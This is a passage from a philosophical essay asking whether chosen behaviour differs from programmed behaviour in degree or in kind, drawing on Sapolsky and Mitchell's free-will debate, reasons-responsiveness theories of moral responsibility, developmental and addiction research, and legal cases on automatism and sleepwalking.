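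The Aristotelian answer that Boyle defends doesn't require a first moment in childhood when a person becomes rational. As Steward describes it, rationality belongs to the kind *human being* and describes what people are like when they develop as they should. A baby is a rational animal who can't reason yet. This explains why people who never learn to speak are not a counterexample, but not when a particular child first chooses anything. Korsgaard's stepping back looks more like something that begins at a particular time, yet small children seem to do it only partly. For example, a toddler may reach for a biscuit, tell herself "no" and take it anyway.

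Kane faces a harder form of the question, because a child's first self-forming action comes from a character she did nothing to form. He answers that the earliest such actions are mostly experiments in what she can get away with. A three-year-old whose father has told her not to pull the cat's tail looks at him and pulls it. She bears very little responsibility for that, but she learns from what happens, and as such choices accumulate, her character becomes more her own work. This account seems true to life, and it makes responsibility for one's character grow by degrees, even if each choice that contributes to it is either determined or not.

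### A reflex with its end held back

Ivan Sechenov's *Reflexes of the Brain* (1863) tried to show that chosen behaviour involves no special power. Sechenov had found that putting salt on part of a frog's exposed brain made the frog slower to pull its foot out of weak acid. He inferred that the brain can hold back reflexes as well as pass them on.

Sechenov then described a thought as a reflex without its final part. Something stimulates the senses and sets off activity in the brain, but no movement follows. A man who is insulted and only thinks about hitting back has gone through the first two stages. Several such reflexes can follow one another, each setting off the next, and the person believes that he is deliberating and that his eventual action began with him. Sechenov thought that the first cause of the action always lies outside the person.

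Later physiologists found activity that needs no fresh stimulus, such as the stepping rhythm of a cat's isolated spinal cord. Sechenov could have answered that earlier stimuli leave traces which act later. But if "reflex" covers any activity that depends on past stimulation, calling deliberation a reflex no longer likens it to a knee jerk. His own theory also contains a difference between deliberation and a knee jerk, since the insulted man can delay his blow while he thinks of prison or of his children, and either thought may stop it, whereas a tapped leg kicks without delay.

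### Chocolate ice cream

The best-known recent denial of free will is *Determined* (2023) by Robert Sapolsky, a biologist at Stanford. Its main opponent has been Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist and neuroscientist in Dublin, whose *Free Agents* came out the same year. *Book symposium on Robert Sapolsky's Determined* (Zamora Bonilla, 2025) introduces a symposium to which both contributed.

*In defense of our lives as biological machines* (Sapolsky, 2025) considers why a woman in an ice cream shop said "chocolate". Seconds earlier she may have smelled chocolate. A miserable day may have raised her stress hormones and made her less willing to risk a new flavour. Earlier causes include her childhood, her development in the womb, the genes for her taste receptors, and whether her ancestors kept cattle. Sapolsky argues that she controlled none of these, and that together they entirely explain what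 sort of person she was at the counter. In his view, she can do what she wants but has no choice about what that is.

Balaguer (2025), in *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom*, replies that Sapolsky has refuted only the freedom to make decisions that no past event has influenced, which nobody believed in. Nobody should want that freedom either, since it would mean deciding without using anything one had learned. Sapolsky answers that he means only the part of the past that made you who you are, but that is the part a sensible person would most want to influence their decisions.

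Balaguer thinks a stronger kind of freedom is still possible. Suppose a person is completely torn between two options and decides anyway. If the chances really are 50–50 at that moment, and nothing else settles the matter, then her conscious decision settles which option she takes. Balaguer says there is no good evidence either way on whether undetermined decisions like this happen. Sapolsky thinks they can't, because hidden biology will always favour one side. Even if they do happen, Balaguer's account has the odd consequence that someone torn between chocolate and vanilla might have this freedom, while the clerk who returns an overpayment without hesitating would not.

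### The judge and the sea slug

Mitchell (2025), in *Undetermined*, reads Sapolsky as saying that the brain enters each situation with a fixed weight for every consideration and computes the answer. He compares this to feeding a country's laws and precedents into an algorithm and letting it pass sentence. He objects that judges exist because nobody could write down in advance how much each factor should count in every combination. Mitchell accepts that habits can handle familiar situations automatically, but says that in a new one a person has to work out what matters, and that she makes her decision by doing that work.

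This is close to Descartes's second test, with judgement in place of the soul, and it has the same weakness. Sapolsky replies that people are not the sort of machine that stores a response for every situation. They generalise, as sea slugs do. Someone who learns not to shove frail old people, except out of the way of something like a runaway car, can apply the same rule to a runaway tram. Language models also generalise, since their weights stay fixed while they answer questions that nobody foresaw. Mitchell is right that new situations call for judgement, but a determined system might be able to exercise it.

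He also argues that brains are noisy, and that decisions could be deterministic only if the underlying processes were. The second claim seems wrong, because engineers build reliable computers from slightly unreliable parts. But Sapolsky has not shown that brains cancel out their noise, and they may not when a person's reasons are evenly balanced.

Mitchell's last argument is that people shape their own characters, for example by practising self-control, so Sapolsky can't assume that our past selves had no control. Sapolsky asks why one person practises and another doesn't. He imagines three people leaving a film about the Rwandan genocide. The first is moved and vows to read about it, the second admires the photography, and the third complains that the cinema was hot. In his view, each reacted as their earlier life had prepared them to. Each accuses the other of circular reasoning or a regress,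 and both have a point, because Mitchell needs some earlier self to have had control and Sapolsky assumes that none did.

*Free Agents vs. Determined* (2025), a law review article, observes that philosophers, neuroscientists and lawyers ask different questions when they discuss free will. The scientists Mitchell and Sapolsky also largely ask different questions. Mitchell mainly wants to know whether people act for reasons, while Sapolsky mainly wants to know whether anyone ultimately deserves blame.

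### What a denier can keep

Mitchell quotes Sapolsky's book *Determined* as saying that we have "no shred of agency", and Fischer, in a review, also takes the book to deny that we are active agents. In 2025, however, Sapolsky wrote that we make conscious choices every day, knowing their likely results, and denied only that we make them *freely*. As the first section defined it, choosing requires selecting an option in light of what one wants, but not having chosen the want. So Sapolsky's customer chose the chocolate, and his argument does not support the view that chosen and programmed behaviour are the same.

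Sapolsky also grants that people differ from other "biological machines" because they can learn how they work and use the knowledge. One recovering alcoholic knows he can sit in a bar and drink soda water. Another knows he can't and stays outside, and a third avoids the street. Sapolsky compares them to pigeons that the psychologist George Ainslie studied in 1974. A pigeon could peck a lever for a little food at once or wait and get more, and 95% pecked. Ainslie then added a second lever that disabled the first for long enough for the pigeon to earn the larger reward, and 30% of the pigeons learned to use it.

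The pigeons probably didn't reflect on their weakness. Ainslie explained such behaviour by supposing that the value of a reward falls steeply with delay, roughly like this:

value = amount ÷ (1 + delay in seconds)

Suppose a reward's value to a pigeon is its size divided by one plus the delay in seconds. If the pigeon can have 2 units now or 4 units in three seconds, the small reward is worth 2 and the large one 4 ÷ 4 = 1, so it pecks for the small one. Ten seconds earlier, the small reward was worth 2 ÷ 11 = 0.18 and the large one 4 ÷ 14 = 0.29, so a pigeon that could disable the lever for the small reward then would do so. The alcoholic who avoids the street may be weighing rewards in the same way, but he can also explain why he takes the long way home, and change his route if a bar opens on it.

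Someone who denies free will can therefore still distinguish a reflex, such as the driver's startle, from a deliberate act, such as her swerve, by asking what would have changed each one. Sapolsky would say she deserves no praise for swerving into the ditch. He would still have good reason to teach her son to check the mirror before braking, but no reason to teach him not to startle.

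## The case for a difference of degree

People who think that choice comes in degrees expect to find cases between programmed and chosen behaviour wherever they look. They point to evolution, childhood, people who are gradually losing control of what they do, and the capacities on which choosing depends. For example, a pigeon that disables a tempting lever and an alcoholic who takes the long way home are both guarding against a later temptation, though the alcoholic understands what he is doing far better.

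### Testing a move before making it

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett sorted creatures by how they find out whether a response is good. A *Darwinian creature* inherits its responses and dies if they are bad enough. A *Skinnerian creature* tries out different responses and repeats those that bring rewards. A *Popperian creature* tests responses in its head first, so it can reject a bad one without risking its life. A *Gregorian creature*, which Dennett named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also thinks with tools that others have made, especially words.

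Dennett's labels fit ways of producing behaviour better than they fit whole animals. A wasp that inspects her burrow fifteen times is behaving like a Darwinian creature, and a woman who lists the pros and cons of two jobs is behaving like a Gregorian one. The same rat can be Skinnerian when it relies on a stored score for a lever and Popperian when it works out what pressing the lever will bring.

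The psychologist Michael Tomasello proposed a different series in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), using living animals as models for extinct ancestors. The earliest animals reacted to things without pursuing goals. Early vertebrates, rather like today's lizards, pursued goals and could hold back when conditions were wrong. Early mammals compared plans before acting, and ancestral great apes also monitored their own decision-making. Humans went on to form goals together and hold themselves to shared standards.

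A series of stages does not by itself show a difference of degree, because one stage may differ in kind from the next. Tomasello thinks that each stage brought a new kind of psychological organisation, so someone who believes in a sharp line could draw it at one of his stages. The argument that every animal closely resembled its parents does not show a difference of degree either, because a small change in the genes can make a large change in the animal. A single mutation, for example, can make a fruit fly grow legs where its antennae should be.

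Evolution makes it unlikely that a complicated ability such as deliberation arrived all at once. It also gives us reason to look for animals that have part of the ability, and researchers have found some, such as a wasp that keeps track of nine nests.

### Rabbits and boats

Newborns can hardly choose anything, but they grow into adults who can. In 2008 Ulrike Klossek, James Russell and Anthony Dickinson gave small children a version of the devaluation test. The children touched pictures on a screen to see cartoon clips, and the researchers then showed them one of the clips until they were bored with it. Afterwards, children older than about two touched the picture for that clip less often, while younger children went on touching it as often as the other picture.

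Older children can fail to act on a rule they know. Philip Zelazo and his colleagues asked children to sort cards showing, for example, red rabbits and blue boats. The children first sorted by colour, then were told to sort by shape. Most three-year-olds kept sorting by colour, even though they could say where the rabbits went in the new game. Most five-year-olds switched to shape.

Individual children tend to sort either nearly all the cards correctly after the switch or nearly all of them wrongly, which may seem to support a sharp line. But the age at which they succeed depends on the cards. Adele Diamond and her colleagues found that many three-year-olds could switch if the colour was in the background instead of on the picture. Even adults, who sort the cards correctly, take slightly longer after a switch. The sudden improvement seems to come when a gradually growing ability becomes strong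 enough for a particular task.

### Dimming or flickering

Abilities that develop gradually can also fade gradually. In 1997 Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid reported that after 17 hours awake, people did as badly on a test of hand-eye coordination as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. After 24 hours, they did about as badly as they did at 0.1%. This is good evidence that coordination fades by degrees, but weaker evidence that the ability to choose does. A joint test by 23 laboratories in 2016 found almost no effect for one version of the popular theory that self-control runs down with use.

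Addiction is more relevant to choice. Carl Hart and colleagues offered regular crack cocaine users either a dose of the drug or five dollars. The users mostly chose a large dose over the money, but they were more willing to take the money when the dose was small. They were strongly drawn to the drug, but what they did still depended on the alternative. Giannone and colleagues similarly describe alcoholism as a systematic bias towards alcohol over healthier options, and say that a particular response lies on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control.

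People with a brain injury can know what to do and still not do it. John Duncan and his colleagues studied patients with frontal lobe damage who could repeat an instruction correctly but ignored it during the task, as the three-year-olds did with the cards. Some healthy people did the same, though less often.

None of this rules out a sharp line between programmed and chosen behaviour. Someone who believes that every act is either chosen or not can say that an exhausted or addicted person makes fewer choices, each of them complete. Over an evening, that person's behaviour would look much the same as if each act were only partly chosen. To decide between these accounts, we need evidence about single acts, such as Wagner's experiment, which suggested that a habit and a goal can both influence the same key press. That experiment supports the view that an act can be partly chosen, though only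 for key presses made in little more than half a second.

Someone who believes in flickering also has to explain why we partly excuse people for a single act. *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility* argues that this is a problem for Kant, who regarded every human action as either entirely free or entirely determined. It also argues that three recent attempts to solve the problem for him fail.

### Votes and boiling water

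The most general argument for a difference of degree is based on what choosing involves. A person who chooses has to notice reasons, compare options and hold back her first response. She can do each of these more or less well, so, on this argument, she can choose more or less fully.

The conclusion does not follow without a further premise. A candidate can get more or fewer votes, but still either wins or loses. Electoral law sets how many votes are enough, whereas nothing obvious sets how well someone must compare options to count as choosing. Anyone who believes in a line between programmed and chosen behaviour therefore has to explain what determines it.

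Those who see a difference in kind may answer that gradual changes in nature sometimes produce sharp divisions. Water heated steadily gets gradually hotter until it boils at 100°C and turns to steam, which is quite unlike water.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers a difference of degree directly from gradual change. It also shows what a new kind would look like. When water boils, several properties change at the same point. The temperature stops rising although the stove is still on, and the steam takes up about 1,600 times as much space as the water did. If choice began in a similar way, awareness, flexibility, restraint and sensitivity to results should all improve sharply together. In the cases discussed so far, some of these are present without others. Children respond to devaluation at two but still cannot switch rules at three, and Duncan's patients still knew a rule when they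 could no longer follow it.

Above about 218 times normal atmospheric pressure, water changes gradually from a dense liquid to a thin gas as it is heated, without boiling. So a sudden change on one route between two states does not show that every route has one. Children and evolving species may have come to make choices by different routes.

### Recognising a reason and acting on it

If choice comes in degrees, we need to say what varies. The most developed answer is *reasons-responsiveness*, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons are different. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the standard account in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), where they treat it as a condition for moral responsibility. They apply it to the *mechanism* that produced an action, such as ordinary deliberation, and ask what that same mechanism would do in other situations.

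Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, explain the two parts of the account:

- *Receptivity* is recognising reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require a pattern that an outsider could understand. Someone who thinks that $1,000 is too much for a Super Bowl ticket but sees nothing wrong with $1,001 hasn't grasped the reason.
- *Reactivity* is acting on the reasons one recognises. Here Fischer and Ravizza require very little. The mechanism must react to a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation.

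They required so little because they believed that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. That would make reactivity all-or-nothing, which is hard to believe in the case of Marcia, an example from Coates and Swenson. Marcia has promised to collect a friend from the airport. She is depressed, can't get off the couch and doesn't go, though she knows she should. She would get up if the building were on fire or if someone credible offered her a million dollars to go out, but it doesn't follow that she could have got up just as easily for her friend.

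Thomas breaks the same promise because he is watching a film he has already seen many times. He and Marcia both pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, but most of us would blame Thomas more. Coates and Swenson explain this by how much would have to change for each to act on a sufficient reason. A duller film would be enough for Thomas, while Marcia would need the fire or the million dollars. They call a situation "near" if it differs little from the actual one, and say that a person is more responsible the nearer the situation in which she would have acted on such a reason.

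The measure needs some care with people like Luther. He would have had what he considered a good reason to recant only in a very different situation, but he was still responsive to reasons, since he would have recanted once he had one. We should ask how much more the situation must change, after a person has a sufficient reason, before she acts on it. For Luther, perhaps no further change would be needed.

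Receptivity comes in degrees too. Coates and Swenson compare two people who have each robbed a shop, Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37. Either would have walked away if they had noticed a security camera, so they react equally well to that reason. But Alexandra understands less of what is wrong with robbery, and this makes her less responsible.

By the same reasoning, a racist who cannot see why he should treat everyone equally would be less responsible for his racism. Coates and Swenson reply that he may have dulled his own sensitivity through years of hateful thoughts, in which case he is responsible for that too. If he simply grew up among people who thought as he does, they accept that he is somewhat less to blame. It is more plausible that he is less to blame than that his behaviour is less chosen. A bigot who turns away a tenant because of her race has certainly chosen to do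 so, in light of values he ought not to have.

### Effort, and what actually moved someone

Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, argues that even a finely graded measure of reasons-responsiveness is incomplete, because praise and blame also depend on how difficult an act is and how much sacrifice it requires. Suppose that a recovering alcoholic and a man who dislikes the taste of wine both refuse it at a party, and that they would accept or refuse it in exactly the same situations. They are equally responsive to reasons, but the alcoholic finds refusing much harder and deserves more credit. Yet it would be odd to say that his refusal was more of a choice. Difficulty seems to be a separate scale from responsiveness, and to matter more for praise than for whether someone chose.

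Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, starts from the idea that an action is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive to reasons *in acting*. This depends on how far reasons, including the absence of reasons against the act, actually helped to cause it. Suppose a father drinks a toast at his daughter's wedding because he is happy for her and because no doctor has told him to stop. If he had tried to refuse, a hidden craving would have made him drink anyway. Since the craving did not actually help cause him to drink, Kaiserman can say that he drank freely.

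Fischer and Ravizza can reach the same verdict by holding the father's actual mechanism fixed and treating the craving as a different one. But such verdicts then depend on how we divide a person into mechanisms. Marcia's depression counts as part of her mechanism. If we treated it as an outside interference, as we did the craving, she would seem as responsive as Thomas.

Kaiserman's approach avoids that problem but has another. Many addicts drink partly for reasons and partly from craving, and the approach requires us to say how much each contributed to a particular drink.

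### Six situations out of ten

A made-up case shows what a graded measure would involve. A man drives home from the pub after three pints. We imagine ten other evenings on which he has a sufficient reason to take a taxi, keeping the way he makes such decisions the same. He recognises the reason on eight evenings and acts on it on six.

receptivity = 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8

reactivity = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75

overall responsiveness = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6

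Another man recognises the reason on only six evenings but acts on it every time, so his overall figure is also 0.6 (0.6 × 1). The first man sometimes ignores a reason he recognises, while the second sometimes fails to recognise it. The single figure doesn't distinguish between these faults, though a magistrate or a wife would want to know which one a man has.

The main objection is that the figure depends on which evenings we imagine. Suppose one of the first man's six successes was an evening when he expected a £500 fine. We could add ten evenings with fines of £501, £502 and so on. He would take a taxi on all of them, and his figure would rise to 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8, although nothing about him had changed.

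We could prevent this by giving each situation a weight:

responsiveness = total weight of the situations in which he acts on the reason ÷ total weight of all the situations

But people will disagree about the weights. Suppose the danger is to himself, from ice or the police, on the six evenings when he takes a taxi, and to other people on the four when he drives. If we count danger to others double, his figure falls to 6 ÷ 14 = 0.43. If we instead count each of the six evenings three times, because ice and police checks are common where he lives, it rises to 18 ÷ 22 = 0.82.

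Coates and Swenson avoid the arithmetic by considering only the nearest situation in which a person reacts, so a lot depends on that one situation. Thomas might readily leave the sofa for a pizza but not for a friend in hospital.

The objection shows that there is no neutral measure of responsiveness, but some comparisons have the same result whatever weights we use. If a third man takes a taxi on the same six evenings as the first and on one more, he is more responsive than the first. A startle scores zero on any weighting, because no reason that arises at that moment can alter it. So responsiveness gives a partial ranking, which orders many pairs but not all.

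Zero is special, but it is the wrong place for a defender of the sharp line to draw it. Any behaviour above zero would then count as chosen, including an ordinary sneeze, since many people could stifle one if a burglar were in the next room. Most habits and tics would also be choices, and the swerve into the ditch would be no more of a choice than any of them.

### One scale or several

Reasons-responsiveness leaves out where a person's reasons came from. Boden offers a way to include this, starting from two conflicting intuitions about autonomy. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described an ant whose winding path is a series of simple reactions to the stones in its way. The ant seems to lack autonomy because the ground controls it. But researchers who build insect-like robots tend to think that a robot following a detailed internal plan is the one being controlled,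 since someone else wrote the plan.

Boden reconciles them by treating autonomy as a matter of degree on three dimensions: how far a response depends on the creature's own history, how far the creature generated the mechanisms that control it, and how far it can reflect on and change those mechanisms. The path of Simon's ant depends very little on the ant's history, and the planning robot did not generate its own plan. Boden adds that people often take unthinking spontaneity as a sign of freedom. A spontaneous act may draw heavily on a person's own experience even though she did not reflect on it, so it can rank high on the first dimension without ranking high on the third.

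Now compare two people. One grew up in a sect whose leaders taught her to want recruits above everything else. She is brilliant at it. She notices who is lonely, changes her approach when it fails, and would give up any method that stopped working, but she never questions the aim. The other is a man who resolved in his twenties, after watching his father's shop go bankrupt, never to borrow money. He reached that view by himself and against his family's advice. At sixty he still won't borrow, even for a week, to pay for repairs that would save his house. Suppose we score them out of ten:

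| | Recruiter | Man who won't borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts what she or he does to the situation | 9 | 3 |
| Formed the controlling aim | 2 | 9 |
| Can reflect on the aim and change it | 3 | 3 |

To say which of them chooses more overall, we would need to know how much adjusting counts relative to forming. He chooses slightly more if the two count equally, but she chooses more if adjusting counts twice as much. Nothing about either of them determines the right weighting. Prochazka's scheme for scoring movements failed for the same reason.

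Other evidence also favours several scales. Giannone and colleagues distinguish habit from *compulsivity*, which means continuing to do something despite its bad consequences. Experimenters measure it in animals by adding an electric shock or a bitter taste to the reward. Studies have found no robust correlation between how habitual animals are and how compulsive they are.

Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, divide responsibility differently. To be responsible, a person needs the cognitive capacity to recognise what is right, the volitional capacity to act accordingly, and a situation that gives her a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. A bank clerk with a gun to her head may have excellent judgement and self-control but very little fair opportunity. Similarly, Aristotle's sailors were fully competent to decide about their cargo but had no good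 alternative to throwing it overboard.

Behaviours can still be compared when there are several scales. The driver's swerve, for example, ranks above her startle on all of them. But sometimes we can't say which of two behaviours is more of a choice until we say what we want to know. The recruiter's flexibility matters most if we want to know whether she would cope in an unfamiliar town, but if we want to know whom to blame for the sect's aims, where she got them matters more.

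### Spasms, sleepwalkers and the law

Courts cannot return a verdict of 0.6. They have to say yes or no, and criminal law shows how a graded difference can support such answers. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state laws, holds nobody guilty of an offence unless their conduct includes a voluntary act or a failure to do something they were physically able to do. Section 2.01 says that the following are not voluntary:

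- a reflex or convulsion
- a movement during unconsciousness or sleep
- conduct during hypnosis or resulting from it
- any other movement that is not a product of the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual"

The last few words class habits as voluntary. The driver's braking was therefore legally voluntary, even if she did not choose it over an alternative. So the legal distinction between voluntary and involuntary acts does not match the distinction between chosen and programmed behaviour. Lawmakers have a good reason to treat habits as voluntary, since people can retrain them and the prospect of punishment gives them a motive to do so. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Commentary on §702-201* uses the same formula for that state's law.

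The word "includes" also matters. In 1956 New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of Emil Decina, who had a seizure at the wheel and killed four children. He did nothing voluntary during the seizure, but he had known that he was prone to seizures and had chosen to drive.

Lawyers call involuntary behaviour of this kind *automatism*. George Bratty strangled a young woman in Northern Ireland and said that a "blackness" had come over him, and there was some evidence that he had epilepsy. The House of Lords upheld his conviction in *Bratty v Attorney-General for Northern Ireland* (1961). Lord Denning explained that an act is involuntary if the muscles do it without any control by the mind, as in a spasm, or if the person is not conscious of what he is doing. An act is not involuntary merely because the person forgets it afterwards or could not control the impulse to do it. A theft driven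 by an irresistible craving would therefore not be involuntary in law, although the thief might have had very little choice.

English judges later ruled on partial control in the case of a lorry driver who drifted along the hard shoulder of a motorway and killed two people. An expert testified that long, monotonous driving had put him into a trance-like state. The Court of Appeal held in 1993 that automatism requires a *total* loss of voluntary control, so reduced control is not enough. The ruling is consistent with control coming in degrees, with the threshold for automatism set at the very bottom of the scale.

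Section *4.2 Voluntariness* of Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code: Guide for practitioners gives a less exact test. Conduct is voluntary only if it is a product of the person's will, and impaired consciousness excuses someone if it deprives them of "the will to act". A jury still has to decide how much impairment does that.

One night in 1987, Kenneth Parks got up, drove some 20 kilometres across the Toronto suburbs, killed his mother-in-law and badly injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and said he thought he had killed people. He argued in his defence that he had been asleep throughout. Sleep experts supported him, the jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in *R v Parks* (1992). If the experts were right, a person can carry out a long, complicated sequence of movements without choosing any of it.

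The year before, the English Court of Appeal had considered Barry Burgess, who attacked a friend while apparently sleepwalking. It also found him not guilty, but classed his condition as insanity, which allowed a court to send him to hospital. Judges in both countries agreed that a sleepwalker does not act voluntarily. They classified sleepwalking differently partly because they had to decide whether each man might do it again and what should happen to him if so.

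The law also recognises degrees above the threshold. In 1867 a Scottish judge, Lord Deas, invited a jury to convict a mentally disturbed man of culpable homicide instead of murder, and England adopted a similar defence of diminished responsibility in 1957. Judges can also consider a person's reduced control when sentencing.

The facts limit where a court can sensibly put such a threshold. A spasm involves less control than a habit, and threatening people with prison would not stop them from startling, so a court that counted startles as voluntary would be mistaken about how they work. But the facts leave a wide range of possible thresholds in the middle, and the choice among them has to depend on the purpose of the rule. A court deciding whether to imprison someone will want to be fairly sure that he could have done otherwise. A doctor deciding whether a drowsy patient has really agreed to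 an operation may require much more than the absence of a trance, and if she is in doubt she can wait until the patient is fully awake and ask again.
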